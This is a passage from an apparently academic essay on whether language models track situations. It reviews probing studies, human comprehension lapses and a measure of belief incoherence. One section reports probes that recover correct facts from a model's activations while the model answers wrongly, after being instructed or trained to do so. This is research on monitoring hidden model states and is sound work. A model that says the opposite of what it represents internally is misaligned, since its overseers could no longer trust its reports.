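| Output format | Comparing the probabilities of the possible answers | The model prefers the same wrong answer |
| Retrieval | Removing unrelated text between the updates and the question | The error remains in a short text |
| Prompting | Asking the same question in other words | The errors depend on the kind of update in every wording |

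A change that fixes a model's lapses must not do the tracking for it. Millière and Rathkopf count a ban on written reasoning as a limit on computation, so for them a model that succeeds only with such reasoning may still be competent. They are right to treat the ban as auxiliary if the claim is that the model can solve the puzzle, but not if the claim is that its activations keep the state, because the written steps then replace the internal tracking we are testing for.

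The most direct check is to examine the model's activations. If they contain the right state when the answer is wrong, a failure of retrieval or output becomes a more plausible explanation for the error. Three studies report something like this.

### Propositional probes

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) built a readout that produces whole statements, such as "Carol lives in Italy". They studied Tulu-2-13b, an instruction-following version of Llama 2, on texts about two people. Each person has a country, an occupation and a favourite food, so every text contains six statements to recover.

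The readout first uses simple probes to find the names, countries, occupations and foods in the activations, then attaches each attribute to the name with the most similar binding information. To find the directions that carry this information, Feng and colleagues erased the binding between two people and their countries, then looked for small changes to the activations that restored it. Fifty directions out of 5,120 were enough.

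They trained the readout on simple English templates and tested it on stories that GPT-3.5 had written from the same facts, in English and in Spanish. Each score below is the number of statements that appear in both the readout and the truth, divided by the number that appear in either. A readout that gets one of six statements wrong scores 5/7, or 0.71.

| Text and condition | Model's answers | Readout |
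|---|---|---|
| English template | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| English story | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish story | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| English template, "Always answer the opposite" | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| English story, "Always answer the opposite" | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish story, "Always answer the opposite" | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Spanish story, after training to answer wrongly | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The readout scored about 0.3 when random directions replaced the binding directions, roughly what we would expect from assigning the attributes to the two people at random. So the readout relies mostly on the binding directions to match each person with the right attributes. Even with the binding directions, it recovered all six statements for only 55% of the English stories, and for 9% of the Spanish stories after the model had learned to answer wrongly.

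These results show that a model can answer wrongly even when its activations contain the right facts. But the wrong answers in the first set of experiments and the last one weren't ordinary lapses, because the model was following an instruction to answer wrongly in the first, and Feng and colleagues had trained it to do so in the last.

In a third experiment, texts specified the genders of people in stereotypically male or female occupations, and the model often followed the stereotype instead of the text. The readout of the model's internal representation was also biased, but less so than its answers. Some errors therefore seem to arise when the model connects a person with a gender, and others when it answers.

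The method can identify only facts from lists the researchers chose in advance, although Chalmers credits it with assembling statements from parts, so that it doesn't need a separate probe for each one. Its results also became noisy when the texts involved three people. Most importantly, the situations in these texts never change, so the study tests stored facts but not how a model updates them.

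### Legible failures

Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, studied mistakes that models had not been instructed or trained to make. They gave 16 open models (410 million to 14 billion parameters) a list of eight nouns, each paired with a task. After 64 random tokens, the model had to name the task for one of the nouns. The pairs changed from trial to trial, so general knowledge couldn't help.

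For each model, the researchers trained a probe on some trials, chose its layer on others, and tested it on the rest. Two models made too few mistakes to study. For the other 14, the probe identified the right task in about 32% of the trials the model got wrong, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight listed tasks. The figure ranged from 8% for Pythia-410M to 65% for OPT-1.3B.

A probe might do this by detecting the most recent task or one that stands out. Ravulapalli and colleagues therefore kept the list fixed and asked about each of its eight nouns. A probe that ignored the noun in the question would be right one time in eight. The real probes were right about half the time, so they were reading something about the pair being asked about. This control apparently includes questions the models answered correctly, so it is less specific to failures than we would like.

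Ravulapalli and colleagues also pushed the activations toward the probe's answer whenever it differed from the model's. Accuracy rose in all eight models they tested, by 17 percentage points on average. The push corrected between 10% and 67% of the wrong answers, but it also made some correct answers wrong. A random push of the same size corrected 2% to 18% of the wrong answers.

On average, the probe was wrong in about two thirds of the cases where the models failed, so most failures gave no evidence that the models knew the answer but didn't say it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, a follow-up by two of the same researchers, explains why even the probe's successes are ambiguous. Suppose a model always leans too far toward Box A. When the key is in Box C, it gives Box A 50% and Box C 45%, and when the key is in Box A, it gives Box A 90%, so its top answer is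 always Box A. A probe trained on the correct labels can correct for this bias and answer "Box C" in the first case. But anyone with access to the model's probabilities could do the same, so in this example there is no hidden knowledge that fails to reach the output.

The follow-up therefore compared a probe on the final activations with a probe on only the scores the model gave to the candidate answers. On 193 mistakes by a fully trained Pythia-1.4B, the activation probe was right 14% of the time and the score probe 18%. This small test gave no sign that the activations contained information missing from the scores. When six other models tracked a variable through Python programs, the probe also never did better than the model's own scores, although it often recovered a value the model had got wrong.

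The result also doesn't extend to updates, the changes that matter most for tracking. When a later instruction replaced one of the tasks, the probe was right on only 31% of Pythia-1.4B's mistakes, close to chance in that version of the test. We therefore can't use *Legible Failures* to discount a model's mistakes after an update.

### Mary and the cheeseburger

de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025), in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, studied stories in which a later event conflicts with something established earlier. They used 25 pairs of stories, 18 of them from experiments with human readers. In one pair, Mary orders a cheeseburger, and only one version has introduced her as a vegetarian. The sentence with the conflict is the same in both versions.

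Linear probes on six Llama and Qwen models distinguished the two versions with 80% to 96% accuracy at the end of that sentence and 60% to 82% at the end of the story. The models themselves were less accurate when asked whether a story was coherent, answering correctly 52% to 77% of the time. On a scale of 1 to 7, Llama 3.1 70B rated the coherent stories 6.5 on average and the incoherent ones 4.6, but for four of the six models the gap was less than one point.

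The information may fade after the conflict, or it may stay at the tokens where the conflict occurred and never reach the end of the text. In the second case, the model could still use it through attention. We can't tell from the ratings which happened. A rating that changes little in response to a conflict also isn't always a mistake. A vegetarian can order a cheeseburger, so a reader might reasonably give a story where that happens a 6 if it is otherwise orderly.

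De Langis and colleagues also acknowledge that the probes might detect surprise instead of incoherence. All six models assigned the conflicting sentence a lower probability, but a surprising sentence can be consistent with what came before. To separate the two, we would need stories with equally surprising events that fit the earlier text. Even a successful probe would show only that the model had detected a conflict, which requires some information about Mary but not a complete picture of her situation.

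### Good-enough comprehension in people

People also make mistakes about texts they seem to understand. In *Good-Enough Representations in Language Comprehension* (2002), Fernanda Ferreira, Karl Bailey and Vittoria Ferraro argued that readers often build a representation that is sufficient for their purpose without being complete or accurate.

Readers of the sentence "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed" first take the baby to be the one Anna dressed, then discover that "the baby" must be the subject of "spit up". By the grammar of the sentence, Anna dressed herself. Many people correctly say that the baby spit up but also say that Anna dressed the baby. They have corrected one part of their interpretation but kept another that depended on the misreading. People make a similar mistake when they are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark and answer "two", although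 they know that it was Noah.

If we credit people with situation models despite such lapses, we shouldn't deny that language models have them because of a few errors. People reading the tidying stories were right only about three quarters of the time on the open questions. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against holding models to standards that people wouldn't meet. Comparisons can also be unfair when people get more preparation than models do. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people who had received instructions and training outperformed models at complicated nested sentences. When Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few examples, they did as well as the people or better.

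Human lapses show that occasional errors are compatible with a situation model, but they provide no evidence that a language model has one. For people, the evidence comes from results like the turtle experiment, in which their mistakes followed the layout of the scene rather than the wording. We should want equally specific evidence for a language model.

People and language models also lapse for different reasons. Forgetting is a weaker explanation for a transformer's lapses, because the transformer can still access the whole text. But a person with a pencil can check each step, so it is fairer to compare a model that must answer immediately with people who can't take notes.

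It helps to compare the kinds of mistakes as well as their number. In the study by de Langis and colleagues, models were more sensitive to events that didn't suit the setting than to behaviour that didn't suit the character. Human reading times showed no such difference (1,968 against 1,914 milliseconds), though the original experiment wasn't designed to look for one. If the asymmetry is real, the models may rely more on general expectations and less on what the story has established about the character.

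The human standard is also irrelevant to some decisions. A hospital that wants a model to track patients' medication should ask how often the model fails and whether anyone will notice, regardless of how often tired doctors make the same mistakes.

### Measuring inconsistency

ConStory-Bench counts contradictions, so a slight conflict weighs as much as a complete reversal. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) offers a way to measure the size of a conflict. The measure starts from a list of statements and the probability someone gives to each. These probabilities are *coherent* if a single probability distribution could produce them all. Their incoherence is their distance from the nearest coherent set of probabilities for the same statements.

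Suppose the key must be in exactly one of three boxes, and a model gives these probabilities when asked about each box separately.

| Statement | Model's probability | Nearest coherent probability |
|---|---|---|
| The key is in Box A | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| The key is in Box B | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| The key is in Box C | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The model's numbers add up to 1.3 and should add up to 1. If q is the model's list and p a coherent one, a simple measure is

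incoherence = the smallest possible value of Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)².

Here the distance is 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.03. Hess and Levine also consider other distances, including some that give more weight to the difference between 0.01 and 0.06 than to the difference between 0.50 and 0.55.

This number matters in practice because, if we score predictions by their squared errors, the corrected list does better wherever the key turns out to be. With the key in Box A, the total error is 0.29 for the model's list and 0.26 for the corrected one. With the key in Box B, the totals are 0.89 and 0.86. Anyone who used the model's original probabilities as betting prices could also be sold a guaranteed loss. Three tickets, one for each box and each paying $1 if the key is there, would cost $1.30 in total and return exactly $1.

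The measure also applies to the same statement after different histories. Suppose two sequences of moves both leave the key in Box C, but the model gives "the key is in Box C" a probability of 0.9 after one and 0.3 after the other. The nearest coherent answer is 0.6 for both, so the incoherence is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. The measure thus gives partial credit where the compression test of Vafa and colleagues would record a pass or a failure.

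A model can be coherent and still be wrong. If it is certain the key is in Box A and certain it isn't in the others, its incoherence is zero even if someone has moved the key. The score also depends on which statements we include and which distance measure we choose, so scores from different tests aren't directly comparable.

Hess and Levine suggest that a model whose internal heuristics nearly agree about a set of statements might be said to have beliefs about them. If the heuristics disagree strongly, the model might lack such beliefs, or the probes might have found the wrong heuristics. Strong disagreement is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it isn't enough to conclude that the model represents nothing.

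### All-or-nothing, graded and restricted claims

One clear lapse shouldn't settle whether a model represents a situation, because people lapse too. The readers who misunderstood the sentence about Anna still knew who was in the scene and what the baby had done. Some people think that a model either represents the situation or doesn't, and that a single lapse is enough to rule it out, but by that standard those readers didn't represent the scene at all. There are still good reasons to look for consistency. If a model represents the situation, moving the key should change its answers to every question about the key, and answers that don't fit together look more like a set of habits. Checking for lapses also leaves the question open to experiment, in keeping with the view in *Still no lie detector for LLMs* that whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical matter.

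On a graded view, a model represents the situation to the extent that the representation is accurate, consistent and used to produce the model's answers. This view fits the approximate results of nearly every experiment, and a measure like Hess and Levine's can quantify one part of the grade. But a single grade can hide important differences between models. The two models with four mistakes in 20 items would receive the same grade, though one is fairly reliable everywhere and the other nearly always fails on removals. A defender of the graded view can report separate grades for accuracy, consistency and use, and for each kind of update, but then the overall grade adds little.

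The third position restricts the claim to a domain. A model might represent where named objects are in short texts but not who holds which suitcase after twenty exchanges. This position agrees with the local world models of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg and makes lapses outside the domain unsurprising. But the claim predicts nothing if we redraw the domain after every failure until it contains only the items the model gets right.

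The restriction is therefore useful only if it is stated before the results are known or follows from a known mechanism. "The model tracks objects except when an instruction removes one with the same name" meets this condition. We can use it to predict, before testing, that adding a second pill would cause errors and that giving that pill a different name would prevent them.
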